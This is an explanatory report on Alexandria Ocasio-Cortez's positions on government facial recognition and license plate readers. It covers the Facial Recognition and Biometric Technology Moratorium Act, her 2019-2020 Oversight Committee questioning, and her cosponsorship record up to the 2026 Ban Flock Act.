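# Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on halting government use of facial recognition

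## What would the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act stop?

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from New York. Since 2019 she has criticised how governments and companies use facial recognition, first in hearings of the House Oversight Committee, which investigates federal agencies, and later in bills and speeches on surveillance.

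Facial recognition software compares an image of a face with stored images to check or find out who a person is. The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act (the Moratorium Act) is a bill that would bar federal agencies from using facial recognition until Congress passes a law permitting it. The bill would also cut off one stream of police grants to states and cities that keep using the technology. A group of Democrats first introduced it in 2020 and reintroduced it most recently in September 2026.

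### How a face search works

A police or immigration search begins with a probe photo, which might be a still from a shop camera, a picture from social media or a snapshot that an agent takes in the street. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing by Congress's own research staff, divides the software's work into detection, feature extraction and comparison. With the choices that people make around the software, a typical search runs like this:

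1. The software looks for a face in the probe photo. Dim light or a blurred image can defeat it here.
2. It turns the features of that face into a string of numbers, the template.
3. It compares the template with the templates in a database (of mugshots or passport photos, say) and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It discards every pair that scores below a threshold, which the agency or the vendor has chosen.
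5. It ranks what remains as a candidate list, with the highest score at the top.
6. A person looks at the candidates and decides whether any of them is the person in the probe photo.

The last step depends on the reviewer's skill. U.S. Department of Justice guidance recommends that police agencies require documented training for staff who use these systems, including how to interpret similarity scores and judge the results.

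The search just described is one-to-many matching, in which the agency has a face and wants a name. One-to-one matching checks a face against a single claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner or an airport officer's camera compares a traveller with the photo in a passport. In both kinds of matching, a false match wrongly links a face to another person's stored image, and a false negative is a failure to link two images of the same person.

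One-to-many searches produce many false matches because each search makes so many comparisons. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly scores two different people above the threshold once in every 100,000 comparisons. A passport gate that does one-to-one checks would let through one impostor in 100,000. But an agency that compares one photo against 10 million faces should expect 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 wrong candidates. If the right person is in the database and the software finds them, the list has 101 names and one is correct. If the right person is not in the database, all 100 are wrong.

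The agency can raise the threshold. If this cuts the false match rate to one in 10 million, the average search produces one wrong candidate, and about 63% of searches still produce at least one (treating the comparisons as independent). A stricter threshold also rejects more true matches (false negatives), especially when the probe photo is poor. Some agencies set no threshold and ask for a fixed number of top-ranked faces, so the search always returns a full list, whether or not the person in the photo is in the database. Real error rates also vary with the photo, the software and the group of people, so no single rate describes a system.

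The size of the database matters as much as the error rate. According to the Congressional Research Service, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) compares a live photo of each departing traveller with a gallery of the people it expects at that airport that day. With a gallery of 10,000 and the first error rate above, CBP would get one wrong candidate in every ten searches, instead of 100 in every search. An agent who stops a stranger in the street has no passenger list to narrow the search. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents reportedly make such stops with Mobile Fortify, a smartphone app that sends a photo of the person's face to CBP's matching service.

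### What federal agencies could no longer do

The Senate text of the U.S. Congress' *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023* (2023) covers any "biometric surveillance system", meaning software that performs facial recognition or other remote biometric recognition, either live or on a recording or photograph. It therefore covers a detective's search on a single still image as well as a network of live cameras.

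The bill defines facial recognition more broadly than everyday usage does. The definition covers any automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify someone, or capture information about them, from the physical characteristics of their face. It also covers software that logs features of the face, head or body to infer emotions, associations, activities or location, even if nobody learns the person's name. "Other remote biometric recognition" covers gait, voice and other immutable traits that a system can read from a distance. The bill does not cover fingerprints or palm prints. It also does not cover automatic license plate readers, because a license plate is not a bodily trait.

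The ban seems to cover one-to-one checks, such as face scans at passport gates, though the text leaves a little room for argument. Its definition of voice recognition mentions both "identifying" and "verifying" a person, while its definition of facial recognition mentions only identifying. Still, a passport gate captures information about a traveller from the traveller's face, and the bill expressly includes airports, ports of entry and border zones in its definition of the United States. Papers, Please!'s *Federal bills would restrict airport facial recognition* (2020), a post on a civil liberties site, read the first version as prohibiting all or most current and planned face scans by CBP and the Transportation Security Administration at airports and borders, at least initially. The Congressional Research Service warns more generally that a broad definition can catch uses that nobody meant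 to ban, such as unlocking a personal smartphone. The Moratorium Act binds only federal agencies and officials acting in an official capacity, so it would not affect private phones, but it might cover a government-issued phone that unlocks with a face.

Within that scope, the bill would bar agencies and officials from acquiring, possessing, accessing or using, in the United States, such a system or information from one that someone else operates. The rule on information would stop an agency from avoiding the ban by having a private company or a city police department run the search and pass on the name. Contractors and subcontractors would count as federal officials. Federal law enforcement agencies could not spend any federal money on buying or using the systems, and other agencies could not use unallocated funds to do so.

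Companies and private citizens could still use facial recognition among themselves. Federal agencies could also still use it abroad, because the ban applies only within the United States.

### Pressure on states and cities

The bill would affect city, county and state police, who make up most American police officers, only through conditions on federal grants. The Supreme Court does not let Congress order states to pass laws, but it does let Congress attach conditions to funding. The bill applies this to the Byrne program, which provides federal grants for state and local law enforcement. From the first fiscal year after enactment, a state or local government could receive Byrne money only if it was complying with a law or policy "substantially similar" to the federal prohibition.

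The condition's effect would depend on how much each government wants the grant. A city that valued its face searches more than its Byrne money could keep them, so Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020), a campaign press release from the day of the first introduction, overstates the condition by treating it as close to a national ban. The sponsors' own summaries also overstate its reach. The Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley's *Pressley, Jayapal, Markey, Merkley Lead Colleagues on Bill to Ban Government Use* (2023), for instance, refers to federal grant funding in general, but the bill names only the Byrne programme.

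A law that only partly restricts facial recognition would probably not be enough to keep the money. Colorado and Washington require a warrant or court order for certain uses, according to the Congressional Research Service. The federal prohibition has no exception for warrants, so a warrant rule is hard to call substantially similar. Boston and Portland, Oregon, which have strict limits, would be closer to qualifying.

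### Evidence, lawsuits and exceptions

Among other means of enforcement, the bill would bar the federal government from using information obtained in violation of the ban in any investigation or any criminal, civil or administrative proceeding. The one exception is a case about the violation itself. Because the bar applies only to the federal government, it would not stop a state prosecutor from using a face match from the local police.

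Anyone harmed by a violation could sue the federal government for actual and punitive damages, legal fees and a court order to stop the violation. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. An official who broke the ban could face retraining, suspension or dismissal.

The act makes few exceptions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal laboratory that measures the accuracy of these systems, could keep testing them, and stricter federal, state or local laws would stay in force. The act has no exception for emergencies, missing children, terrorism or national security, and an agency that wanted one would need Congress to grant it.

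### Why a ban with no end date is a moratorium

A moratorium is a halt that lasts until a stated condition is met. Here the condition is a new act of Congress that explicitly authorises the use, and the bill sets out what such an act must describe "with particularity":

- which agencies may use the system, which biometric, for what purposes, and which uses remain off limits
- how long agencies may keep the resulting information, who may see or share it, and how to audit access
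- minimum accuracy rates, with audits, and accuracy figures by gender, skin colour and age
- protections for due process, privacy, free speech and association, and for racial, gender and religious equity
- a way to make sure that agencies comply

Congress could lift the halt piece by piece, for example by authorising only one-to-one passport checks at airports. An agency could not lift it by regulation. A rule like the one the Department of Homeland Security published in October 2025, which extended CBP's face scans to all noncitizens entering or leaving the country, would not satisfy the condition. The list works as a default and a political benchmark, but it could not bind a future Congress, which can always amend or repeal an earlier statute. A later majority could authorise face searches with weaker safeguards if it said so clearly.

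The halt would continue if Congress did nothing, and the bill's supporters differ on whether it should ever end. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Recognizing the Threats* (2021) describes a pause until Congress can enact a comprehensive set of rules. Several sponsors also favored a pause in a press release for the 2021 version, the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal and Lawmakers Introduce Bicameral Legislation*. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon wanted a moratorium until critical safeguards existed, and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wanted the technology "on ice" until there was proof that it could work effectively and safely. In the same release, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a ban on all law enforcement use. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future compared facial recognition to nuclear weapons, as something that regulation cannot make safe, but backed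 the bill as a pause at the least. Supporters of regulation and supporters of a complete ban can both vote for the bill because it leaves the choice between them for later.

### Four introductions and no vote

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington introduced the first version on 25 June 2020, together with Merkley and Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts. The House was due to pass the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, a police reform bill, the same day, and Jayapal linked the two bills in her office's *Jayapal Joins Rep. Pressley and Senators Markey and Merkley to Introduce Legislation* (2020). The House version went to the Judiciary and Oversight committees and died there. LegiScan's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2020* (2020), a bill tracker's record, lists 18 House sponsors, all Democrats,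 and Ocasio-Cortez is not among them.

The sponsors reintroduced the bill on 15 June 2021, with Representative Rashida Tlaib of Michigan now among its leaders in the House. ProPublica's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2021* (2021) shows 16 cosponsors (members who formally sign on to another member's bill) and no action after the bill went to committee. LegiScan's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023* (2023) shows that the third version, introduced on 7 March 2023, had 15 House sponsors, including Jayapal but again not Ocasio-Cortez. It also got no further than committee.

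The bill's backing in the House did not grow between 2020 and 2023, and no Republican backed it. But Republican opposition cannot fully explain its failure, because Democrats controlled the House and its committees during the first two attempts.

The text barely changed over these years. The provisions of the 2023 version differ from those of the U.S. Congress' *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2021* (2021) only in saying that a "Federal official" serves the "United States Government" instead of the "Federal Government", which doesn't change the substance. The sponsors' seven-point summary also stayed almost the same. In 2020, 2021 and 2023, the sponsors misspelled "gait" in their promise to prohibit "gate recognition".

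In February 2026, Markey, Merkley, Wyden and Jayapal introduced a narrower bill, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act. It would ban facial recognition and other biometric identification systems only at ICE and CBP, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026). It borrows the Moratorium Act's ban, its bar on evidence and its right to sue. Unlike the older bill, it would also require the agencies to delete, within 30 days of enactment, the biometric information they had already collected, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to limit the Department of Homeland Security's use*.

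Lawmakers reintroduced the full Moratorium Act on 25 September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, names Tlaib, Jayapal, Pressley, Markey and Merkley as the sponsors and reports that the bill again ties federal grants to matching bans in the states. Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, notes that federal biometric systems would still need explicit authorisation from Congress. The bill will lapse, as its predecessors did, unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

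## What did Ocasio-Cortez say about facial recognition on the Oversight Committee?

The Oversight Committee held its three facial recognition hearings on 22 May 2019, 4 June 2019 and 15 January 2020, the last five months before the first Moratorium Act. Ocasio-Cortez, then in her first term, spoke at all three. She had a few minutes each time and used most of them for leading questions, so some of her views have to be inferred from what she asked witnesses to confirm.

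### Amazon and ICE

Ocasio-Cortez began with Amazon, asking whether the company could scan people's faces without their consent and sell the result to the government without their knowledge, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology: Part I* (2019), the official transcript of the May hearing. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to study bias in such software, said yes. Ocasio-Cortez then entered into the record an October 2018 Washington Post article reporting that Amazon had met ICE officials about a system that could identify immigrants.

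Ocasio-Cortez said nothing more about immigration that day. A sales meeting is weak evidence, since it does not show that ICE bought or used the software. Neema Singh Guliani of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told the committee that ICE had met with Amazon and appeared to use CBP and State Department systems, but that "we know little else", and she asked members to find out more. None of the three hearings had a witness from ICE.

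### Whose photos do the police search?

Ocasio-Cortez's main complaint in May was that people had not consented to facial recognition. Clare Garvie, who studied police use of the technology at Georgetown University's law school, agreed that Facebook, Microsoft and many other technology companies were involved as well as Amazon. But when Ocasio-Cortez asked whether Americans were "essentially being spied on" without their consent, Garvie said that most police systems search driver's licence or mugshot databases, so the photos come from government agencies and not from companies.

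Ocasio-Cortez thanked her and moved on, but the correction matters because a company can supply the police with matching software, photos to search, or both. Amazon was selling software, and the police usually had the photos already. Someone who has never opened a Facebook account can still appear in a police search because they once applied for a driver's licence.

Her point about consent survives the correction, and it applies more directly to government than she had suggested. At the June hearing, whose transcript is the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology: Part II* (2019), Kimberly Del Greco of the FBI said that 21 states ran searches of their photos at the bureau's request. An elected official had signed the agreement in only one of them, Illinois. The state laws that the FBI relied on were older than its face searches. Gretta Goodwin of the Government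 Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that the FBI could search about 640 million photos across its own and its partners' databases, most of them from passports and driver's licences. (The figure counts photos, not people.)

There was soon an exception to Garvie's description, too. Three days after the January 2020 hearing, The New York Times reported that a start-up called Clearview AI had collected billions of photos from Facebook and other websites and was selling police the ability to search them. Clearview's service was much closer to what Ocasio-Cortez had described.

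### A right to one's own face

Her most ambitious argument in May was constitutional. She asked Guliani which Supreme Court case had identified the right to privacy. Guliani could not recall the original one and offered Carpenter v. United States, a 2018 decision on phone location records. Ocasio-Cortez wanted a different answer: Roe v. Wade, the 1973 decision that recognised a right to abortion under the Fourteenth Amendment. Her reasoning went roughly as follows:

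1. Roe rests on a right to privacy, which the Fourteenth Amendment implies.
2. That right protects a person's whole body, including the face, and not only the uterus.
3. So the principle that keeps a legislator out of her womb should also "keep Facebook and algorithms off of all of our faces".

Ocasio-Cortez did say that this was only part of the case for privacy. Guliani replied that privacy concerns went beyond the face, to voice and gait recognition, but she did not endorse extending the argument from the womb to the face.

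The argument had problems even in 2019. The Supreme Court had recognised a constitutional right to privacy before Roe, in Griswold v. Connecticut (1965), a case about contraception. More importantly, the Fourteenth Amendment restrains state governments and the Fifth Amendment similarly restrains the federal government, but neither restrains a private company like Facebook. Restricting a company's use of facial recognition takes a statute, such as the Illinois law that Guliani described to the committee, which requires consent for the use of biometric information and lets people sue.

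Roe also concerned a different kind of privacy. It protected a decision about one's body from government interference, whereas a face search obtains information about a person without touching them or stopping them from doing anything. In Whalen v. Roe (1977), an unrelated case, the Court considered New York's central computer file of patients who received certain prescription drugs, which is closer to a face database. The Court acknowledged that people have an interest in keeping personal matters private but let New York keep the file.

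In June 2022, the Supreme Court overruled Roe in Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization. The majority wrote that its decision cast no doubt on precedents unrelated to abortion, so Griswold still stands. But the Court is unlikely to derive a right over one's face from Roe now that it has refused to derive a right to abortion from the Fourteenth Amendment.

Part of her appeal to the Fourteenth Amendment does not depend on Roe, because the amendment also guarantees due process and equal protection of the laws. Garvie had invoked both against police face searches. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor on the panel, agreed with Ocasio-Cortez that the amendment was one source of constitutional concern. An equal protection claim would still be hard to win, because the Supreme Court generally requires proof that the government meant to discriminate, and higher error rates for one group would not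 be enough by themselves.

### What Carpenter offers instead

Carpenter, which Ocasio-Cortez passed over, gives her argument a firmer basis. It rests on the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, so the overturning of Roe did not affect it. The police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court held that they generally needed one, because such records reveal a person's movements over time.

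A network of cameras that recognises every passer-by could produce the same kind of record. Ferguson thought the Court might well object to such a system. It is less clear that Carpenter applies to the most common police use, a search of one still photo against a mugshot database, which yields a name but no history of movements. The Court also said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

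Even a favourable ruling might come late. Guliani said the Court decided Carpenter some two decades after people began using mobile phones. She knew of no federal appeals court that had ruled on live facial recognition or on searches of driver's licence photos. Defendants can't challenge a search that nobody has told them about. Ferguson said "the Fourth Amendment will not save us" and advised Congress to legislate.

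A victory under Carpenter would bring a warrant requirement, much less than the halt in the Moratorium Act. The best reason to go further came from Garvie's answer to Representative Justin Amash of Michigan, who asked whether cameras could look for one suspect under a warrant without gathering information about innocent people. Garvie said no, because the system has to scan everyone else's face to find the suspect's.

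### Questions for the FBI

Two weeks later, in June, Ocasio-Cortez no longer cited Roe. She began by reading from the Fourth Amendment and asked Del Greco whether the FBI ever obtained a warrant before using facial recognition. Del Greco replied that the mugshots in the FBI's database came from arrests. Ocasio-Cortez tried again, arguing that scanning a person's face and comparing it with a database is "akin to searching their face". Del Greco said the FBI did not do real-time searching.

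Neither reply answered Ocasio-Cortez's question, which was about any search at all. The first was about how the FBI got the stored photos, and the second was about live video. Del Greco's answers to other members suggest that the FBI did not require a warrant. She told the chairman, Elijah Cummings of Maryland, that an FBI field office needed an active investigation or an "open assessment", an earlier stage of inquiry. When Ocasio-Cortez asked whether outside police forces needed a warrant to use the FBI's system, Del Greco said only that they needed a law enforcement purpose.

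Ocasio-Cortez then turned to protests. Cummings had marched in Baltimore in 2015 after Freddie Gray, a Black man, died following his arrest. Cummings later learned that police had reportedly run social media photos through facial recognition to find people in the crowd with outstanding warrants. Ocasio-Cortez asked whether the FBI had ever used the technology at or near a protest, rally, school, hospital or courthouse. Del Greco said it had not.

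This was the clearest answer Ocasio-Cortez got from the FBI, but it covers less than it seems to. Del Greco helped run the division that keeps the FBI's criminal records. When another member produced purchase records for social media monitoring software, Del Greco said she would have to ask other parts of the bureau. She also did not know whether police in Chicago or Detroit, which had both bought live facial recognition, sent images from it to the FBI for matching.

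Finally, Ocasio-Cortez asked whether "generalized facial surveillance should be permissible" and whether it undermined the First Amendment, which protects speech and assembly. Del Greco said the FBI wanted the best and fairest system and followed its guidelines.

### Opting in at the airport

In June she also questioned Austin Gould of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which was testing face scans with CBP and Delta Air Lines at Atlanta's airport. She asked whether passengers gave explicit consent. Gould said they could choose not to take part. "So it is opt out, but not opt in," she said, and he agreed.

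Under an opt-in rule, the airport scans only passengers who say yes, while an opt-out rule lets it scan everyone who does not object, including people who missed the sign or thought they had no choice. Gould said that the Atlanta pilot was closer to opt-in than its label implied, because staff invited passengers to stand in front of the camera and no camera photographed them automatically.

Other answers that day leave some doubt about how informed the choice was. TSA gave its notices in only one language and, as far as Gould knew, did not count how many people declined. Representative Katie Hill of California cited a Washington Post report that about 25,000 passengers a week used the terminal and about 2% opted out. The opt-out rate doesn't show how many of the rest actively agreed and how many simply followed the queue.

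Ocasio-Cortez also asked what happened to the photos. Gould first said that the image was "not retained at all", then that it was not retained on the camera. The camera sent each image to CBP's matching service, and he had already referred Hill to CBP for questions about that system's privacy and security. He did not see how the airlines could capture data from the process in the current pilots.

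An opt-in rule would still let travellers choose a face scan, while the Moratorium Act, if it covers such checks, would bar the scan even with the traveller's consent.

### False matches that nobody discloses

In May, Ocasio-Cortez asked Buolamwini a quick series of questions about accuracy. Buolamwini agreed that the software worked best on white men, who also designed most of it, and said that it was already worsening inequality in criminal justice. In her testimony, she gave error rates of at most 1% for lighter-skinned men and over 30% for darker-skinned women. These rates came from tests of software that guesses a person's gender, not software that matches a face to an identity.

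She made a more concrete argument about policing in January 2020, at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020). She described a hypothetical case to Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, in which the police stop someone because of a false match and that person never learns of the match. Ocasio-Cortez spoke of "automating injustices". Representative Jimmy Gomez of California had described a similar case the previous May, in which officers with drawn guns surround a driver who does not know that software has labelled him a violent felon.

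Witnesses at the earlier hearings had supported at least the claim of secrecy. Garvie said that New York police had made nearly 3,000 arrests using facial recognition and that the vast majority of those defendants were never told. The public defender in Pinellas County, Florida, reported that in 15 years the sheriff's office had never disclosed a face search as evidence that might help a defendant. Asked whether the FBI told defendants about face searches, Del Greco said she did not believe that was part of the process.

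Disclosure matters because the candidate list can help the defence. Garvie cited a case from a sheriff's office in Washington County, where the software gave one man a confidence score of 90% and another 70%. The police charged the second man. A defence lawyer who knew this could ask why they had passed over the first. The Supreme Court's decision in Brady v. Maryland (1963) requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the accused, and Garvie and Guliani argued that it covers such results.

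"Automating injustices" also describes a problem that better software would not remove. Garvie told the committee that Black Americans are overrepresented in mugshot databases. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a city's residents but 50% of the people in its mugshot database, and the software is equally likely to make a mistake about anyone in the database. Half of the wrong candidates will come from that group. Because of past arrests, each of its members is then four times as likely as another resident to be wrongly listed.

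None of this shows how often a false match leads to a stop. Del Greco said she knew of no innocent person arrested because of an FBI search, but also that the FBI had no database tracking whether its searches helped or harmed anyone. Guliani told the committee that nobody had full data on wrongful arrests, partly because defendants were not getting notice.

### Governments and companies

Ocasio-Cortez told reporters in May that she was worried about surveillance by corporations as well as by the state. In her closing remarks that month, she warned of companies trying to "squeeze a dollar out of every bit of information about your life" and of foreign governments trying to hack the databases.

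The worry about hacking was reasonable. By January, Representative Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts could cite a breach of CBP data on 100,000 people and another at Suprema, a biometrics company, that affected 27 million.

Ocasio-Cortez differed from the committee's senior Republican, Jim Jordan of Ohio, in her view of companies. He was as alarmed as she was about government use, but said in January that he had no intention of "unnecessarily hampering" private technology. Whittaker's testimony that day gave a reason to consider government and private use together. She said that private companies build most of the systems governments use, so trade secrecy and law enforcement exemptions together hide how the systems work and where they are used.

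The Moratorium Act, which leaves private use alone, would deal with only half of this concern.

### Who asked for a halt?

Ocasio-Cortez did not call for a halt at any of the three hearings, but several witnesses did. In May, Buolamwini, Garvie and Guliani all asked Congress for a moratorium on police use. Ferguson wanted a ban on general face surveillance, strict warrants for other searches, and a pause if Congress failed to regulate. In January, Jordan asked Whittaker whether she wanted a "flat-out moratorium" on government use, and she said yes. Two witnesses from the technology and security industries opposed the idea.

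Some of her colleagues went further than she did. Jordan said in May that it was "time for a time out". Representative Peter Welch of Vermont thought a moratorium made a lot of sense. Pressley, who helped introduce the Moratorium Act a year later, said that federal agencies should not use the technology without authorisation from Congress, which is the bill's central rule. In June, Representative Mark Meadows of North Carolina, a Republican, told TSA to stop its pilot until it could show it had legal authority.

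Ocasio-Cortez ended her remarks in May with "We got to get something done" and said she looked forward to working with Republicans. That "something" could have been a moratorium or a much weaker measure. The bill Jordan described in January would have required transparency and accountability when federal agencies bought or used facial recognition, but he did not say it would make them stop.

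## Which measures to halt government surveillance has she backed?

Ocasio-Cortez has cosponsored a ban on facial recognition in federally assisted housing and led a bill against license plate cameras. She did not cosponsor the Moratorium Act in 2020 or 2021, and she had not cosponsored the 2023 version by July 2024. It is unconfirmed whether she has cosponsored the September 2026 version or the narrower bill against ICE and CBP.

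### Face scans in federally assisted housing

Representative Yvette Clarke of New York introduced the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act on 25 July 2019, seven weeks after the Oversight Committee's second hearing on facial recognition. BillTrack50 (2019), a bill-tracking site, lists Ocasio-Cortez among the bill's 11 sponsors. The bill's text (U.S. Congress, 2019) names only Clarke, Pressley and Tlaib, so Ocasio-Cortez joined after it was introduced.

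Starting a year after enactment, the bill would have barred owners of certain federally assisted rental housing from using facial or other biometric recognition anywhere in their units, buildings or grounds. They could not, for instance, have replaced front-door keys with face scanners. The Department of Housing and Urban Development would also have had to report on every known use in the previous five years, including why owners installed the systems, who lived in the buildings and how the systems affected those residents.

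Some owners of such housing are public agencies, but the bill dealt with them as landlords and did not restrict police or immigration agents. It went to the House Financial Services Committee, on which Ocasio-Cortez then sat, and advanced no further.

Members must cosponsor a bill again when it is reintroduced in a new Congress. Clarke reintroduced the housing bill in April 2025, and its first cosponsors were again Pressley and Tlaib, according to the U.S. Congress' *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2025* (2025). We Vote Project's summary of that version, *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2025*, also lists Becca Balint of Vermont, but not Ocasio-Cortez. Her support is therefore confirmed only for the 2019 version.

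### The Moratorium Act's cosponsors

| Version | House sponsors | Sponsors from New York | Ocasio-Cortez |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (H.R. 7356) | 18 | Clarke, Espaillat, Velázquez | Did not sign |
| 2021 (H.R. 3907) | 17 | Clarke, Espaillat | Did not sign |
| 2023 (H.R. 1404) | 15 by July 2024 | Bowman, Espaillat | Had not signed by July 2024 |
| 2026 | Full list unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

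Early lists of sponsors can be misleading, because members often join a bill weeks or months after its introduction. The first version had ten House sponsors by 22 July 2020, based on the names in *Momentum Builds for Markey, Merkley, Jayapal, Pressley Legislation* (2020), from Sen. Edward Markey's office. By BillTrack50's count, eight more had joined by the time the bill died, but Ocasio-Cortez was not one of them. The second version had eight sponsors at its introduction, according to the U.S. Congress record, and eventually had 17. The third started with 11 House sponsors, named in Fight for the Future's *Massive coalition throws weight behind reintroduced facial recognition ban bill* (2023), and had gained four more by July 2024.

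That leaves about six months, until January 2025, in which she could still have signed the 2023 version. The September 2026 version may have House sponsors besides the three leaders named in press coverage.

A missing signature is weak evidence of opposition. Clarke signed in 2020 and 2021 but had not signed the third version by July 2024. She reintroduced her housing ban the next year, so she had not given up on restricting the technology. Representative Ilhan Omar of Minnesota has the same record on the three versions. Members can also press for a halt through letters to agencies, which cosponsor lists leave out.

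Still, Ocasio-Cortez had plenty of opportunity. Pressley and Tlaib, who entered the House with her in 2019 and often vote with her, signed all three versions. She had also shown with the housing bill that she was willing to back a ban on facial recognition.

### The bill against ICE and CBP

Ocasio-Cortez may or may not have sponsored the ICE Out of Our Faces Act. Quiver Quantitative's *ICE Out of Our Faces Act*, a bill page from a financial data company, lists the number of House sponsors as nine but doesn't name them. It would have been an obvious bill for her to join, since she had raised ICE's interest in facial recognition as early as May 2019.

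An automated summary on the same page defines the officers covered as people authorised to perform immigration enforcement, "including" employees of ICE and CBP. If the summary is accurate, the ban might extend to local police officers whom ICE has deputised for immigration work. Jayapal introduced the House bill on 4 February 2026. It went to a subcommittee on border security the next day, and Quiver Quantitative records no action since.

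### What she has said about ICE and AI companies

On 24 June 2026, Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause data centre construction. She again raised ICE's dealings with technology companies, saying in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), "We have seen ICE partner with AI companies to surveil Americans."

This is a stronger claim than she made in 2019, when she had only a newspaper report of a meeting between Amazon and ICE. But it is vague. She named no company, product or incident, and "surveil" could refer to face scans, license plate readers or software that combines government records. She criticized ICE surveillance in general, without mentioning facial recognition or calling on ICE to stop using it.

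### The Ban Flock Act

On 2 October 2026, Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Ban Flock Act with Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley. The bill covers automatic license plate readers rather than facial recognition. It would prohibit federal agencies from using the readers and block federal funding to state and local governments that use them, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (2026).

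A plate reader photographs each passing vehicle, and software turns the plate into text. The system stores the plate number with the time and place, and police can later search for everywhere the cameras recorded that car. It can also alert officers immediately if the plate is on a list of wanted vehicles. A match identifies the car's registered owner, who may not have been driving.

Flock Safety, the company in the bill's title, is the largest US vendor. Ocasio-Cortez's office says Flock has more than 120,000 cameras, which record 20 billion vehicles a month. The United States has roughly 290 million registered vehicles, so Flock's cameras record the average vehicle a little more than twice a day. Cars in cities with many cameras will appear much more often, and some rural cars hardly at all.

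Despite its title, the bill applies to every vendor, including Motorola and Axon, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hawley, Sanders Bills Target Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site The Record. This matters because some police departments have dropped Flock and signed with a competitor.

Ocasio-Cortez's argument for the bill resembles the one she made against facial recognition in 2019. She said that companies like Flock collect people's data without their consent and that the bill would "enforce our constitutional right to privacy". The constitutional claim is somewhat stronger here than it was for a single face search, because plate readers record a car's movements over time, and Carpenter was about records of a person's movements. She also said that the companies were "weaponizing this data against working people to make record profits", but she gave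 no example in her statement.

### How it compares with the Moratorium Act

Both bills would bar federal use and put financial pressure on states and cities. Neither could replace the other, because the Moratorium Act does not cover license plate readers, and a city that removed all its plate readers to comply with the Ban Flock Act could still use facial recognition.

The bills' funding conditions also differ. Under the Moratorium Act, a state or city needs a law or policy similar to the federal ban to keep its Byrne grants, so a town that had never bought facial recognition software could lose the money for lacking such a policy. The Ban Flock Act, as her office describes it, penalises use, so a town without plate readers would not have to pass anything.

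The Ban Flock Act may put much more money at stake, because her office refers to "federal funding" without limiting it to one programme. But the Moratorium Act's sponsors used similarly broad language for a bill that affects only Byrne grants, so the Ban Flock Act may also be narrower than its description suggests. If it did cover all federal funding, states would have good grounds to challenge it. In NFIB v. Sebelius (2012), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money for refusing to expand the programme.

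The bills may also differ in how they treat second-hand information. The Moratorium Act would stop a federal agency from using the results of someone else's face search. A ban on "using" plate readers might not stop an ICE agent from asking a city police officer to look up a car, unless the text also covers information from other people's systems. The funding condition would help, since a city that had given up its cameras would have nothing to look up.

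Ocasio-Cortez said the bill would protect people from "both corporate and government surveillance", but the two provisions her office describes apply to governments. Shops and homeowners' associations can also run plate readers, and a ban on federal use would not cover them, although Flock would lose revenue if its government customers left.

Her two partners on the Ban Flock Act have both formally backed the Moratorium Act since 2020.

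### Republican bills on the same cameras

Republicans have shown much more interest in restricting plate readers than in the Moratorium Act, which none of them had cosponsored by July 2024. In early September, Reason's *A new bill reflects the bipartisan backlash against Flock-enabled mass surveillance* (2026) cited criticism of the cameras by President Trump's allies and surveys showing resistance across the political spectrum. But the Republican bills are separate from Ocasio-Cortez's, and *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras* (Ludwig, 2026) presents them as rivals.

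Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the Stop Flock Abuse Act on 30 September, two days before the Ban Flock Act. His bill would keep the cameras and regulate them. Among other things, as Bot Mutiny reports, it would:

- stop vendors and local governments from selling or sharing the data with anyone outside government
- exempt drivers' data from public records requests
- require officers to get written approval before a search, with routine audits by supervisors
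- require encryption and limit storage to 10 days, where Flock now allows 30 in many cases

These rules would make it harder for an officer to look up a former partner's car, or for a company to buy a list of someone's journeys, but the cameras would still record everyone who drives past. At the average rate above, the 10-day limit would cut the stored history of a typical car from about 70 sightings to about 23. For comparison, the Supreme Court held in Carpenter that obtaining even seven days of phone location records was a search, though phone records reveal a person's movements in far more detail than a few plate readings do.

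The safeguards in Hawley's bill, such as audits and encryption, address much of the misuse of the cameras and might attract votes that a ban would not. But they do not address Ocasio-Cortez's objection, which is that the cameras are "keeping track of our every move" in the first place.

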